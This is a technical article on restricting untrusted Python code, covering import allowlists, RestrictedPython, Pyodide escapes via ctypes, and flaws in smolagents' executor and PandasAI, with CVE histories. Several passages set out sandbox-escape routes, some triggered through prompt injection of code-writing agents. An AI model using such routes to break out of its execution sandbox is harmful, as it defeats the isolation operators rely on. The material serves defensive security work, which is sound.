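Some developers search the source text with patterns instead of parsing it. Spacing, quoted text and unusual characters in names can make such a search give wrong results. Python converts some of these characters to ordinary letters, so if the code spells `open` in the full-width letters of East Asian typefaces, the tree contains plain `open`, but a text search for `open` misses it.

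Patterns work better as an allowlist of characters. A formula that contains only digits, spaces, brackets, dots and the four signs `+`, `-`, `*` and `/` cannot contain a name, so it cannot refer to a function, a module or an attribute. For basic arithmetic, this one-line check keeps out names as well as the tree checker does. It rejects `1e6` because of the letter, and it still permits `9**9**9**9`. If formulas may contain variables, the pattern has to permit letters and is much less useful.

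Bytecode is closer than the syntax tree to what the interpreter executes. It makes explicit some operations that are implicit in the tree, such as the call that a decorator makes. An old recipe on ActiveState, a site for sharing code, compiles an expression, compares its instructions with a list of permitted ones and returns the same compiled object, so the host never parses the text again. pwntools' *pwnlib.util.safeeval*, part of a toolkit for security competitions, uses the same method. Its function for constants refuses `[1]+[2]` because `BINARY_ADD` is not on its list.

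But the compiler has already simplified the code by this stage. Coghlan's listings show that it turns `1+1` into an instruction that loads the number 2, so a check for constants would accept the sum. A function's body is in a separate code object among the constants, so a checker that reads only the outer instructions will miss it.

The instructions also change more between Python versions than the tree does. The ActiveState recipe assumes that an instruction takes up one or three bytes, but since Python 3.6 each has taken two. Python 3.11 replaced `BINARY_ADD`, `BINARY_POWER` and the other arithmetic instructions with a single `BINARY_OP`, which in Python 3.14 also fetches items from lists and dictionaries. A checker can therefore no longer allow addition but refuse powers by instruction name alone. It also has to read the number stored with the instruction, whereas in the tree `Add` and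 `Pow` are still separate nodes.

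## Restricting which modules the code can import

A formula checker can reject every import, but a program that analyses a table usually needs a few modules, such as `math`, `json` or the data library pandas. The host needs a list of permitted modules and a way to enforce it. The host can check the import statements before the code runs, replace the function that Python calls for each import, add a hook to Python's module search, or remove modules from the installation.

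### Checking the import nodes

An `Import` node represents a statement such as `import json, math`, and an `ImportFrom` node represents one such as `from math import sqrt`. This function compares both with an allowlist:

```python
ALLOWED = {"json", "math", "statistics"}

def check_imports(tree):
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            modules = [alias.name for alias in node.names]
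        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            modules = ["." * node.level + (node.module or "")]
        else:
            continue
        for module in modules:
            if module not in ALLOWED:
                raise ValueError(f"Line {node.lineno}: {module} is not allowed")
```

The function reads `alias.name`, which is the module's real name, so `import os as math` fails the check. The dot in `from .json import loads` marks a relative import, which searches the program's own package. Python stores the number of dots as `level`, and a checker that ignored it would treat this local module as the permitted `json`.

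Because this check runs before the code does, it can report which line the author needs to change. A user on the forum of the workflow product n8n quotes one such error in the thread *`N8N_RUNNERS_STDLIB_ALLOW` is not working in docker compose file*: "Line 2: Import of standard library module 'datetime' is disallowed."

Allowing a package can also let in submodules that the list does not mention. If the list contains `xml`, then `from xml import sax` passes, and Python loads the submodule `xml.sax`. The syntax tree doesn't show whether `sax` is a submodule or a function. To control submodules, a developer therefore has to list the names that a program may import from each package.

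The checker must separately refuse the name `__import__` and keep `importlib` off the list, because calls to them have no import node.

### Replacing the import function

When an `import` statement runs, Python looks up `__import__` among the builtins available to that code and calls it with the module's name. The host can supply its own version:

```python
def guarded_import(name, globals=None, locals=None, fromlist=(), level=0):
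    if level != 0 or name not in ALLOWED:
        raise ImportError(f"{name} is not allowed")
    return __import__(name, globals, locals, fromlist, level)

exec(code, {"__builtins__": {"__import__": guarded_import, "print": print}})
```

The guard receives the final name, even if the code assembled it from pieces while running. Python also calls the guard for modules already in the cache. But it calls the guard only for code that uses this set of builtins. The code inside `json` has the ordinary builtins, so it can import any module.

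A host can instead replace `__import__` in the `builtins` module, which all the modules in the process share. The guard then also controls imports inside libraries, and most libraries will fail until the developer has listed everything they import. n8n's *Task runners* says that Python steps can import nothing by default, and that once an operator permits a package, the same list applies to the package's own imports. For example, pandas imports `pytz`, so the operator must permit both. Operators can exempt a package's own imports with a setting, but the documentation warns that this means trusting every installed package, since a compromised one could load modules that the list would otherwise block.

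Strict rules can lead users to turn the list off. In *Error in Python runner*, another thread on n8n's forum, code failed with an error about `_imp`, a module that Python's import system uses. One user worked around the error by allowing every module.

`importlib.import_module()` doesn't call `__import__`, so this guard has no effect on it. The guard is also a Python function, so code that can read its `__globals__` attribute can find `ALLOWED` there and add to it.

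### Installing an import hook

Python keeps its finders, the objects that locate modules, in a list called `sys.meta_path`. A host can put its own finder at the front:

```python
import sys

class Gate:
    def find_spec(self, fullname, path=None, target=None):
        if fullname not in ALLOWED:
            raise ImportError(f"{fullname} is not allowed")
        return None

sys.meta_path.insert(0, Gate())
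```

Returning `None` passes the search on to the next finder. This hook covers the `import` statement, `__import__()` and `importlib`. It also receives the full name of each submodule, so for `import xml.dom`, Python calls it with `xml` and then with `xml.dom`.

The hook cannot distinguish which code is importing a module, so it applies to imports by the host and every library too. A host should install it in a separate process that does nothing except run the code.

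The main weakness of an import hook is that Python searches the module cache, `sys.modules`, before calling the hook. An ordinary Python process loads `os` before running the program's first line, so a hook that forbids `os` is never called for it. The host can delete `os` from the cache, but other modules keep their references to it, and a library that imports it again later will fail.

### Removing the module

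If a module is not installed, no form of import can load it, so a developer can block third-party packages by not installing them. n8n combines this with an allowlist. In its recommended setup, code runs in a separate container, and n8n's *Set up task runners* tells operators who want an extra package to install it in that container and also add it to the allowlist.

Parts of the standard library are harder to remove. Deleting the compiled module `_ctypes` makes `import ctypes`, Python's interface to native code, fail. But some modules are built into the interpreter, such as `posix`, which has the functions behind `os` on Linux and macOS. Removing those requires rebuilding Python without them. The code must also be unable to write to the folders that Python searches, or it could put a module back.

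| Method | When it acts | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking import nodes | Before the code runs | Names in import statements | Imports through function calls; imports inside permitted modules |
| Replacing `__import__` for the code | At each import by that code | The final name, however the code produced it | Imports through `importlib`; imports inside permitted modules |
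| Installing an import hook | When Python searches for a module | The full name of each module and submodule | Modules already in the cache |
| Removing the module | At all times | Nothing, and it needs no inspection | Other modules with the same powers |

Of the four, only removal also deals with code that gets a module without importing it.

### What a permitted module leads to

The standard `json` module imports `codecs`, which handles text encodings and contains a function for opening files. This makes `codecs` an attribute of `json`, so a program that may import `json` can write `from json import codecs`. The import node and the call to `__import__` both name `json` as the module, so a check on module names allows the import. A program that may import a module can therefore, in practice, use everything that module refers to.

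Agenta, an open-source platform for building language-model applications, had a vulnerability of this kind. Users could write Python code to evaluate a model's answers, and this code ran inside the server process under RestrictedPython. Agenta's developers had allowed it to import NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. According to MITRE's *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026), part of NumPy had imported `inspect`, Python's introspection module. Through `inspect`, anybody with an account could reach the cache of loaded modules, find `os` there and run commands on the server.

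RestrictedPython blocks attribute names that begin with an underscore, but none of the names on this route do. They are names of modules that NumPy's developers had ordinary reasons to import. The host was at fault for permitting NumPy, and RestrictedPython could not check whether that decision was safe.

The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-27952 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Entries usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10. GitHub scored this one 8.8, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) gives a score of 9.9 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD's score is higher only because it counted the harm as extending beyond Agenta itself.

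Agenta's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.48.1 by removing NumPy from the list, although people who score numerical results are likely to want that library. From version 0.60, they replaced RestrictedPython with a different way of running the code. smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, had a similar problem in its local executor. Corgea's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* reports that attackers could use permitted modules and functions to run any code they liked.

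A module can also be dangerous in its normal use. The pandas function `read_csv` accepts a web address as well as a file name, so code that may use pandas can make network requests without importing `socket` or any other networking module. SpatialClaw's checker needed its separate search for methods such as `.to_csv` because its agent could otherwise have written files through a permitted library.

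### A permission list that the code could change

Some hosts try to control which parts of a module the code can use. For example, they can replace NumPy with an object that looks like it but exposes only the attributes on a list. PandasAI, a library that has a language model write Python to answer questions about a table, used such an object but stored the list as one of the object's own attributes. The checked code could therefore permit another attribute with an ordinary call to the list's `append` method and then use that attribute.

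NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers found this while reviewing an internal tool built on PandasAI. They also reached functions in modules that the trusted libraries had imported, as in Agenta's case. A user could trigger all this by wording a question so that the model copied the harmful code into its answer.

The host should keep such a list outside the objects it gives to the code. Storing the list as a `frozenset`, Python's unchangeable set, prevents the code from adding to it. The code could still replace the whole set, so the host must also prevent it from assigning to the variable or attribute that holds the set.

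The repair took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and PandasAI's maintainers released changes in July that dealt with NVIDIA's example. In November, NVIDIA sent them a new example that still worked. The vulnerability was assigned CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. The maintainers added a language model that judges whether the code is safe, but NVIDIA considers it open to further bypasses. They also added an extension that runs the code in a container, the only measure that limits what a program can reach after it has passed every check.

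### Seven products that omitted the same module

In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) reported that seven products had the same gap in their restrictions. They work for Cyera, a data security company, and presented the study at the DEF CON security conference in August.

All seven run Python in WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers and other JavaScript programs can execute. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and cannot read outside it. But it can call any function its host supplies, and validating the program's instructions before they run does not limit what those functions do.

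The products use Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly with Emscripten. Emscripten also generates a JavaScript layer that connects the compiled program to its host. This layer imitates an operating system's files and other services, and it includes functions that run a string as JavaScript in the host. Pyodide is popular because a developer can embed it in a JavaScript application with two lines of code, without running a separate Python service.

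Developers commonly add a denylist that covers `os`, `subprocess` and `js`, Pyodide's module for using JavaScript objects from Python. All seven products left `ctypes` available. In the configurations that Tokarev and Pearl tested, Python code could use `ctypes` to look up Emscripten's functions by name, including those that run JavaScript. Calling one of those functions let the code escape WebAssembly, because the JavaScript ran in the host with the host's permissions.

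n8n's restrictions show how narrow such a denylist can be. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, found that n8n replaced `os.system`, which runs a command, with a function that raises an error. It also blocked the `js` module and one route to JavaScript's function constructor. But `os.system` is only a Python wrapper around a compiled function, and `ctypes` could call that function directly. A second bypass used an internal Pyodide function that evaluates code, which could run it in a context where n8n's replacement was not in use. Removing `ctypes` would not have closed that route.

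In *Cellbreak*, Tokarev (2026) found three ways for code to escape the spreadsheet program Grist. Two used `ctypes` to run either a command or JavaScript. The third used Python's class hierarchy to recover the full set of builtins and needed no native interface.

| Product | What it uses Python for | JavaScript host | CVE and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Steps in automated workflows | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 |
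| Grist | Spreadsheet formulas | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 |
| Terrarium | Code from users or language models | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 |
| smolagents' WebAssembly executor | Code from an agent's model | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 |
| langchain-sandbox | Code in language-model applications | Deno | None |
| stlite | Data applications in browsers and on desktops | Node.js, if the developer selects it | None |
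| cibuildwheel | Tests of Python packages before release | Node.js | None |

All seven products tested failed, but this doesn't show how often Pyodide products fail in general, because after the first two discoveries Tokarev and Pearl looked for products likely to have this gap. Their checklist starts with a search for Pyodide and then for `ctypes`. They also found more repositories with similar restrictions and did not test them all. The study is better evidence that developers working separately can all forget the same module. The developers of picklescan also forgot it, according to GitLab's *Picklescan does not block ctypes* (2025). Their tool checks files of stored Python objects for dangerous content.

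An allowlist would have blocked `import ctypes` even if nobody had anticipated it, but it would not have stopped Grist's class-hierarchy route. Tokarev and Pearl also recommend removing the dangerous functions from the WebAssembly file when it is built, so that code cannot call them through `ctypes`. A developer who does this should inspect the file that customers receive, because a later build may include the functions again.

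### What an escape gains under Node.js and Deno

Node.js and Deno both run JavaScript outside a browser. A Node.js program can normally read files, start other programs and read environment variables with all the permissions of its process. Node.js has a permission system, but it is off by default. Code that escaped its restrictions in n8n could therefore use whatever n8n could, including the passwords and access tokens for the services it connected.

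Deno blocks these operations unless whoever starts it allows them with options such as `--allow-read` for files, `--allow-net` for the network and `--allow-run` for starting programs. Code can still escape from Pyodide into Deno, but it then has only the permissions Deno was given.

Those permissions can be broad. smolagents started Deno with `--allow-run` so that agents could run tools, which also let escaped code start programs. Programs that Deno starts run with the user's operating-system permissions rather than Deno's, so `--allow-run` largely cancelled Deno's other restrictions in this configuration.

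langchain-sandbox is a more puzzling case. Tokarev and Pearl report that its Python code could call the compiled function `system()` through `ctypes`, and that Deno's setting for starting programs did not govern the call because it went through Emscripten's imitation of system calls. This sits awkwardly with their general account, in which Deno's permissions limit what escaped code can do. Whatever the call could actually reach, a developer who relies on Deno's permissions should test them from inside Pyodide, with the same options as in production.

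GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* (2026) describes mcp-run-python, a Pyodide tool outside the study that did not block the `js` module. Its Deno settings also let the code send requests to other services on the same machine. Such services often trust local requests, so network permission can be dangerous even if it excludes the internet.

### What the maintainers did

n8n's maintainers acknowledged the report on the day they received it, 27 October 2025, and patched the flaw on 24 December. The August study dates n8n's fix to October and Grist's to December, but those are the months in which Cyera reported the flaws. The patch for n8n consisted mainly of making a different system the default. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, n8n had offered ordinary Python in a separate "task runner" process as an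 option since version 1.111.0, and version 2.0.0 made it standard.

How well a separate process isolates code depends on the process's permissions. In n8n's internal mode, which is still the default, the runner uses the same user account as n8n and can reach the same data. n8n's documentation calls this mode "insecure by design" and recommends the external mode, which puts the runner in another container. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes a later escape from the new Python system, which had not restricted some built-in objects enough. The escape could give an attacker control of the whole n8n host in internal mode, while in external mode it might expose other tasks on the runner.

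Grist's maintainers moved Pyodide from Node.js to Deno in version 1.7.9, released on 20 January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24002 Detail* (2026) gives the reason: "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier". The new version grants Deno access to environment variables, so operators should keep passwords out of them. Operators can bypass Deno by setting `GRIST_PYODIDE_SKIP_DENO=1`, but this restores the original risk.

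The flaw Tokarev reported in Grist affected only installations that had selected Pyodide. Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, which handles a program's system calls outside the host's kernel and which Grist had long recommended. Tokarev's warning that an escape could compromise a hosted service with many customers therefore applies to other companies that host Grist with Pyodide.

The model developer Cohere built Terrarium specifically to run untrusted code, but it had the worst outcome of the seven. It had two separate flaws. The first was in a JavaScript object that Terrarium gave to the Python code as a harmless stand-in for a web page. The object inherited from JavaScript's basic object type, and code could follow that inheritance to reach the host's functions. Cohere fixed this in version 1.0.1 and then archived the project. The second flaw, the `ctypes` route, remains in that version.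 CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) covers only the first flaw and advises users to upgrade to 1.0.1 or move to another product, so users who upgrade are still exposed to the second.

By May 2026, Hugging Face had removed smolagents' WebAssembly executor, which was an optional alternative to the default local executor. The maintainers of langchain-sandbox archived their project after receiving the report. Neither decision fixes copies that are already installed.

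The maintainers of stlite and cibuildwheel changed nothing and said that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolating it. Their position is reasonable. stlite packages data applications written with the Streamlit framework, and its users normally run an application because they trust the developer. On the desktop, it keeps Python inside a restricted browser component by default. Code can escape to Node.js only if the developer has turned on an optional setting to let the application open the user's folders.

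cibuildwheel builds packages and runs their tests, often on a machine that also holds the credentials for publishing them. A malicious test could steal those through Pyodide. But when cibuildwheel builds the same package for Windows or macOS, it runs the tests in ordinary Python, where no escape is necessary. Blocking `ctypes` in Pyodide would protect very little unless the maintainer also kept the publishing credentials away from every test. The fix is to run the tests in one job and publish from another.

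Tokarev and Pearl accept that a library may leave isolation to its deployers if its documentation clearly says so. By that standard, Terrarium's position was much weaker than cibuildwheel's, because people installed Terrarium for its isolation. Unless the documentation explicitly names the attacker that a restriction is meant to withstand, a deployer should assume that it withstands none.

### Vetting a module before permitting it

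A developer can learn a good deal about a module by listing the other modules that it refers to:

```python
import importlib
from types import ModuleType

def reachable_modules(name):
    start = importlib.import_module(name)
    found, queue = {start.__name__}, [start]
    while queue:
        for value in vars(queue.pop()).values():
            if isinstance(value, ModuleType) and value.__name__ not in found:
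                found.add(value.__name__)
                queue.append(value)
    return found
```

For `math`, the function returns only `math`. For `json` in Python 3.14, the result includes `codecs`, `builtins` and `sys`, which are enough to bypass any module allowlist if the code can read attributes freely. The function may miss other reachable modules because it doesn't follow references through classes, functions or dictionaries.

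The following procedure uses this function and should take an hour or two for a small module. For a package as large as pandas, it will probably show that no list of names can confine the code.

1. Write down which functions the task needs. If there are only a few, give the code those functions and not the module. The checker must also refuse the attributes that lead from a function back to its module.

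2. Read the module's documentation for functions that open files, use the network, start programs, load other modules or run text as code. Include functions that read stored Python objects, because loading such a file can run code. If the module has any of these, permitting it grants the same powers.

3. Import the module in a new process that has no credentials and no network access. Compare `sys.modules` before and after to see what else it loads.

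4. Run `reachable_modules` in the same process. Look for `os`, `sys`, `builtins`, `importlib`, `inspect`, `subprocess` and `ctypes`, and for any module that the documentation of a permitted package describes as internal.

5. Try to remove what the task doesn't need, starting with `_ctypes`, and run a collection of legitimate programs to see whether they still work. Some packages use `ctypes` themselves. With Pyodide, also list the functions that the compiled file makes available.

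6. Suppose that the module leads to everything in the process, and list the files, passwords and services that the code could then use. If that list is unacceptable, refuse the module or move the code to a process that has access to none of them.

7. Record the exact versions of Python, the module and its dependencies, and permit only those. Repeat the procedure before any upgrade, because a new version can import a module that the old one did not.

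## Limiting what the code can reach while it runs

A static check can refuse `order.__class__`, but it cannot determine whether `getattr(order, name)` is safe, because the object and the final name exist only once the program runs. A runtime guard receives both and either returns a result or raises an error, though it is hard to make every access go through the guard.

### A shorter set of builtins

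The simplest guard is to leave some builtins out of the dictionary that the host passes to `exec()`:

```python
exec("print(open)", {"__builtins__": {"print": print}})
```

This raises `NameError: name 'open' is not defined`. The dictionary must contain the `__builtins__` entry. If the host passes an empty dictionary, Python adds the full set of builtins and the line prints `<built-in function open>`.

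Functions that open files are obvious candidates for removal, but some other candidates are less obvious. An old copy of RestrictedPython's list, found in the source code of Trinity Desktop, includes a reason for each omission. The list leaves out `compile` so that the code can't produce new code, and `globals` because it gives uncontrolled access to a namespace. It also leaves out `dir`, which lists an object's attributes, as "a general purpose introspector, probably hard to wrap".

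A builtin function stays in memory even when the host leaves out its name. `print.__self__` is the `builtins` module, so the host in the example has in effect supplied every builtin to any code that can read that attribute. Reducing the set of builtins is therefore of little use without also restricting attribute access.

### Guarding attribute lookups

A developer might replace `getattr` with a stricter version:

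```python
def guarded_getattr(obj, name, *default):
    if type(name) is not str or name.startswith("_"):
        raise AttributeError("This attribute is not allowed")
    return getattr(obj, name, *default)

exec(code, {"__builtins__": {"getattr": guarded_getattr, "print": print}})
```

The function compares the exact type because code that can define classes could make a kind of string whose own `startswith` always returns `False`.

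Replacing `getattr` with a guarded version affects only code that calls the function by name. The guard raises an error for `getattr(2, "__class__")`, but `print((2).__class__)` still prints `<class 'int'>`. This is because Python compiles the dot to the instruction `LOAD_ATTR`, which finds the attribute directly without looking up the name `getattr`.

Python has no setting that sends every dot through a function of the host's choice. The host can get the same effect by rewriting the syntax tree before compiling it:

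```python
class GuardReads(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_Attribute(self, node):
        self.generic_visit(node)
        if not isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Load):
            raise ValueError("Attributes are read-only")
        return ast.Call(ast.Name("_getattr_", ast.Load()),
                        [node.value, ast.Constant(node.attr)], [])

tree = ast.fix_missing_locations(GuardReads().visit(ast.parse(source)))
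code = compile(tree, "<visitor>", "exec")
```

This turns `order.total` into `_getattr_(order, 'total')`. A chain such as `order.customer.name` becomes two nested calls, so the guard receives both `order` and `order.customer`. The host puts `guarded_getattr` into the code's namespace as `_getattr_`, and should also keep it as the replacement for `getattr`.

The code must not be able to define its own `_getattr_`. A checker therefore has to refuse names that begin with an underscore wherever a program can create a name, including in function definitions, parameters and imports. It is easy to miss one of these places. According to RestrictedPython's *Changes*, the package permitted imports of the form `from module import *` until version 4.0, released in 2019. Such an import could bring in names that begin with an underscore and replace protected builtins.

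### How RestrictedPython rewrites a line

RestrictedPython grew out of Zope, a web application server, and became a separate project in 2007. Its base policy is a class called `RestrictingNodeTransformer`, which has a method for each type of node, according to RestrictedPython's *API overview*. Some of these methods refuse the node and others rewrite it. Take this line:

```python
order.total = order.total + fees[0]
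```

After rewriting, it is equivalent to this:

```python
_write_(order).total = _getattr_(order, 'total') + _getitem_(fees, 0)
```

The line now calls three guards. `_getattr_` receives the order and the name of the attribute, `_getitem_` receives the list and the position, and `_write_` receives the object that the line is about to change. If any guard raises an error, the assignment does not happen.

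RestrictedPython inserts the calls, but the embedding program has to supply most of the functions. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* calls the package "the raw material for restricted execution" and lists what a policy needs:

| Name | When the code uses it | What the host decides |
|---|---|---|
| `_getattr_` | It reads an attribute | Whether to return the attribute |
| `_getitem_` | It reads an item from a list or dictionary | Whether to return the item |
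| `_write_` | It is about to change an object | Whether the object may change |
| `_print_` | It prints | Where the output goes |
| `__import__` | It imports a module | Which modules it may have |
| `__builtins__` | It uses a builtin | Which builtins exist |

If the host forgets to define `_getattr_`, the first attribute access fails safely with a `NameError`. A permissive guard is more dangerous because everything appears to work. The documentation sets `_getattr_` to Python's own `getattr` in an example that only demonstrates printing, and a developer who copies that line gets a guard that blocks nothing. RestrictedPython would still reject a literal `order.__class__` when it compiles the code, but the code could now use the `format` method of strings, which the default guard blocks.

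A good policy depends on the application. Plone, a content management system built on Zope, lets its administrators add scripts through the web. Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* shows that the system takes its attribute guard from Zope's access-control package, which also contains the rules on what each user may do. The guard can therefore allow `document.title` for one user and refuse it for another, which no static check could do.

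According to RestrictedPython's *Usage in frameworks and Zope*, compilation returns the compiled code, a list of errors, a list of warnings and the names that the program uses. If there are any errors, there is no code to run. The package works only with CPython. Its developers describe it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment" but say that it helps to build an environment for running untrusted code, so the developer who writes the policy carries most of the responsibility.

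### What RestrictedPython's guards missed

RestrictedPython's list of changes records five security repairs since 2023, four of them with CVE numbers.

| Version | What the restriction missed | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0, November 2023 | Attributes that lead to Python's internals | CVE-2023-37271 |
| 7.0, November 2023 | Attribute lookups inside format strings | CVE-2023-41039 |
| 7.2, August 2024 | A possible breakout through `safer_getattr`, the package's own attribute guard | None listed |
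| 7.3, September 2024 | Objects attached to error messages, and the `string` module | CVE-2024-47532 |
| 8.0, January 2025 | `except*`, a form of error handling | CVE-2025-22153 |

The format-string flaw shows that rewriting can only guard attribute lookups that appear in the syntax tree. `"{0.real}".format(2)` reads the attribute `real` of the number 2, but the name is inside a string, and Python's compiled formatting code does the lookup. The rewritten tree therefore has a guard call for `format` but none for `real`. The fix covers `format` and the similar `format_map`, on individual strings and on the `str` class, as well as `string.Formatter`, a class that does the same job.

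`string.Formatter` also let code bypass the attribute guards in django-moo, a server for text-based virtual worlds whose users can write programs. The project's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* describes two guards, one for attribute access with a dot and one that replaces `getattr`. Neither affected `string.Formatter`, because one of its methods calls the real `getattr`. Code could use that method to get from an ordinary object to the layer that reads and writes the database. django-moo's developers removed `string` from the list of permitted modules. RestrictedPython's optional set of extra builtins, `utility_builtins`, includes `string`, so a host that offers the whole set should use RestrictedPython 7.3 or later.

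The 2024 flaw came from a language feature added in Python 3.10, which stores a reference to the object that lacked the attribute in the `obj` field of an `AttributeError`. Code that catches the error can read the object from that field. If the failed lookup happened inside a library, this may be an object that the guards would otherwise block access to.

`except*` lets a program handle several errors at once. RestrictedPython's developers permitted it in version 6.0, in November 2022, and withdrew it 26 months later because of a possible escape, adding that it was probably useless in restricted code. They had been more cautious about `...`, Python's `Ellipsis`, which they permitted in May 2019 but withdrew that September because nobody had checked its security implications. They did not permit it again until May 2026. Withholding a feature until someone has checked it is slightly less convenient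 for users, but it is the better policy for any restriction that attackers will test.

The developers had brought the package's test coverage to 100% in 2019, before any of the five repairs. Full coverage means only that the tests run every line of the package, so it can't reveal a missing rule.

### An interpreter inside the interpreter

RestrictedPython still passes compiled code to CPython to run. The LocalPythonExecutor in smolagents instead executes the syntax tree itself, node by node, with a handler for each type of node. Fairhead's formula evaluator works the same way but covers much less of Python. To run `total = price * 2`, LocalPythonExecutor looks up `price` in its own dictionary of variables, multiplies the value by 2 and stores the result under `total`.

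This gives the host a place to count and inspect every step. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's security tutorial, describes several limits as they stood in version 1.13.0:

- The code can import only modules on a list. The tutorial says that nothing is on it by default, though one of the error messages it prints lists 11 standard modules that the user had not added, including `math`, `random` and `re`.
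- The executor caps the total number of elementary operations, and it stops a `while` loop after a million iterations.
- It refuses a forbidden module even when the code reaches it through a permitted one. Python's `random` module keeps a reference to `os` under the name `_os`, and the executor answers an attempt to use it with "Forbidden access to module: os".

Later versions also stop the code after 30 seconds by default and cut its printed output at 50,000 characters.

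A cap on operations is a good defence against `while True: pass`, but it doesn't limit how much work each of the evaluator's steps causes. The formula `9**9**9**9` needs only a few steps, and the evaluator cannot interrupt Python's compiled code while it calculates the power. In another example from the tutorial, code that may use the image library Pillow fills the disk by saving thousands of pictures, and ten thousand saves are still far below the limit of a million iterations.

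### Three flaws in the executor

According to Hugging Face, the executor at about version 1.9.2 refused submodules whose names matched a list of dangerous patterns. In announcing a later release, Hugging Face said that the executor instead examined "every return value during execution" and blocked dangerous modules and functions, whatever names the code used for them.

CVE-2025-5120 showed that the evaluator did not examine every value. In `list(map(abs, [-1, 2]))`, the evaluator handles the calls to `list` and `map`, but `map` is compiled code and calls `abs` without going back to the evaluator. Miggo's *CVE 2025 5120*, a security company's analysis of the patch, found that the evaluator gave code access to powerful builtins such as `getattr` without a guard, and that it checked the value of a finished expression but not the results of calls made inside functions such as `map`. An expression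 could therefore obtain a forbidden module and still pass the check if its final value was a harmless list.

The repair wraps such a function when the code looks up its name, so the check applies wherever the function is called. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records the flaw in version 1.14.0 and the repair in 1.17.0. Miggo's account is one outside reading of the patch, but it is consistent with NVD's description.

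CVE-2025-9959 concerned names such as `__class__`, which have two underscores on each side and which Python reserves for internal use. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail* (2025), the executor did not fully validate these attributes, so code could escape. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists every version before 1.21.0 as affected. Hugging Face blocked calls to double-underscore methods in version 1.21.0.

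That repair was also incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* reports a remaining weakness in a development version of 1.25.0, in the handlers for calls, `with` statements and augmented assignments such as `total += 1`. Python runs double-underscore methods for all three without the code having to name them. For example, `total += 1` calls `__iadd__` if the object has that method, and `with` calls `__enter__` and `__exit__`.

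An evaluator like this one has dozens of handlers, and every handler that needs a rule must apply it. A developer who builds one should put the attribute check in a single function and have every handler fetch attributes through it. The tests can then search the evaluator's source for any handlers that fetch attributes another way.

### How the documentation changed

The early tutorial, from about version 1.9.2, called the executor "more secure" than the ordinary Python interpreter and said that its developers had never observed any damage. It also acknowledged that no local Python sandbox can be watertight and that only isolation makes it secure to run a model's code. But it played down the danger by saying that a targeted attack would require tampering with the model itself. Exploiting CVE-2025-9959 requires only prompt injection, so even a well-known model from a reputable supplier can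 be used in an attack if it reads a web page containing malicious instructions.

The reference pages were more misleading than the tutorial. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* for version 1.25.0 still said that the restrictions on imports and builtins made the executor "suitable for running untrusted code". That version was released on 14 May 2026 (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*), eight months after CVE-2025-9959 was published.

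In version 1.26, the same paragraph of the reference says "It is not a security sandbox". The front page of Hugging Face's *smolagents* package adds that the executor "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary", and describes its restrictions as best-effort mitigations. Hugging Face now directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor.

The two versions of the reference describe the restrictions in almost the same words, so the main change is in what Hugging Face promises. The new wording is right, but the executor is still useful against unintentional mistakes in model-written code, such as an endless loop or a careless import of `os`. Users who followed the version 1.21.0 announcement's recommendation to use the WebAssembly executor for untrusted code may need to reconsider, because researchers later escaped from that executor too.

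### Audit hooks

All the guards so far depend on the route that the code takes, such as a dot, a call to `getattr` or an import statement. Python also has a mechanism that reports an operation at the point where the interpreter carries it out. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed these *audit hooks*, and Python has had them since version 3.8. (A PEP is a formal proposal for a change to Python.) An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls with the name of an event and its details:

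```python
import sys

def watch(event, args):
    if event == "socket.connect":
        raise RuntimeError("Network connections are not allowed")

sys.addaudithook(watch)
```

After this, any attempt to connect through Python's `socket` module fails, including one made by a library on the code's behalf. Python raises other events when the program is about to open a file, import a module, compile a string or load a native library. A developer can see them all by passing `print` as the hook.

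Hooks have advantages over a replaced builtin. The code cannot remove them, and they run whatever name the code used to reach the function. They also have little effect on speed when none are installed. Dower reports that the vast majority of Python's standard benchmarks then ran within about 5% of their previous speed, some faster and some slower.

A hook can stop an operation by raising an exception. The code might catch the exception and try something else, so Dower advises generally terminating the interpreter afterwards. A hook can also end the process immediately, which is safer if the process only runs the untrusted code.

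Even so, Dower writes that the proposal "is not sandboxing". He argues that earlier attempts to build a sandbox into CPython all failed because Python itself needs the functions that a sandbox would have to remove. For example, Python must be able to compile text into bytecode to import a module from source. If that ability remains anywhere in the process, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower intended the hooks mainly for logging. He considers detecting an intruder more important than blocking one early, because a blocked intruder tends to switch to an approach that is harder to detect.

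In 2021, the security competition AntCTF x D^3CTF included a challenge with a sandbox made of audit hooks, and Python's security team then received several reports of ways to bypass it. Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021), a Python core developer, replied that these were not flaws in Python. He explained that hooks work as a denylist, so any operation without an event is a gap, and closing the gaps one by one is "a whack a mole game". For example, according to PEP 578, assigning a new entry to `sys.modules` raises no event.

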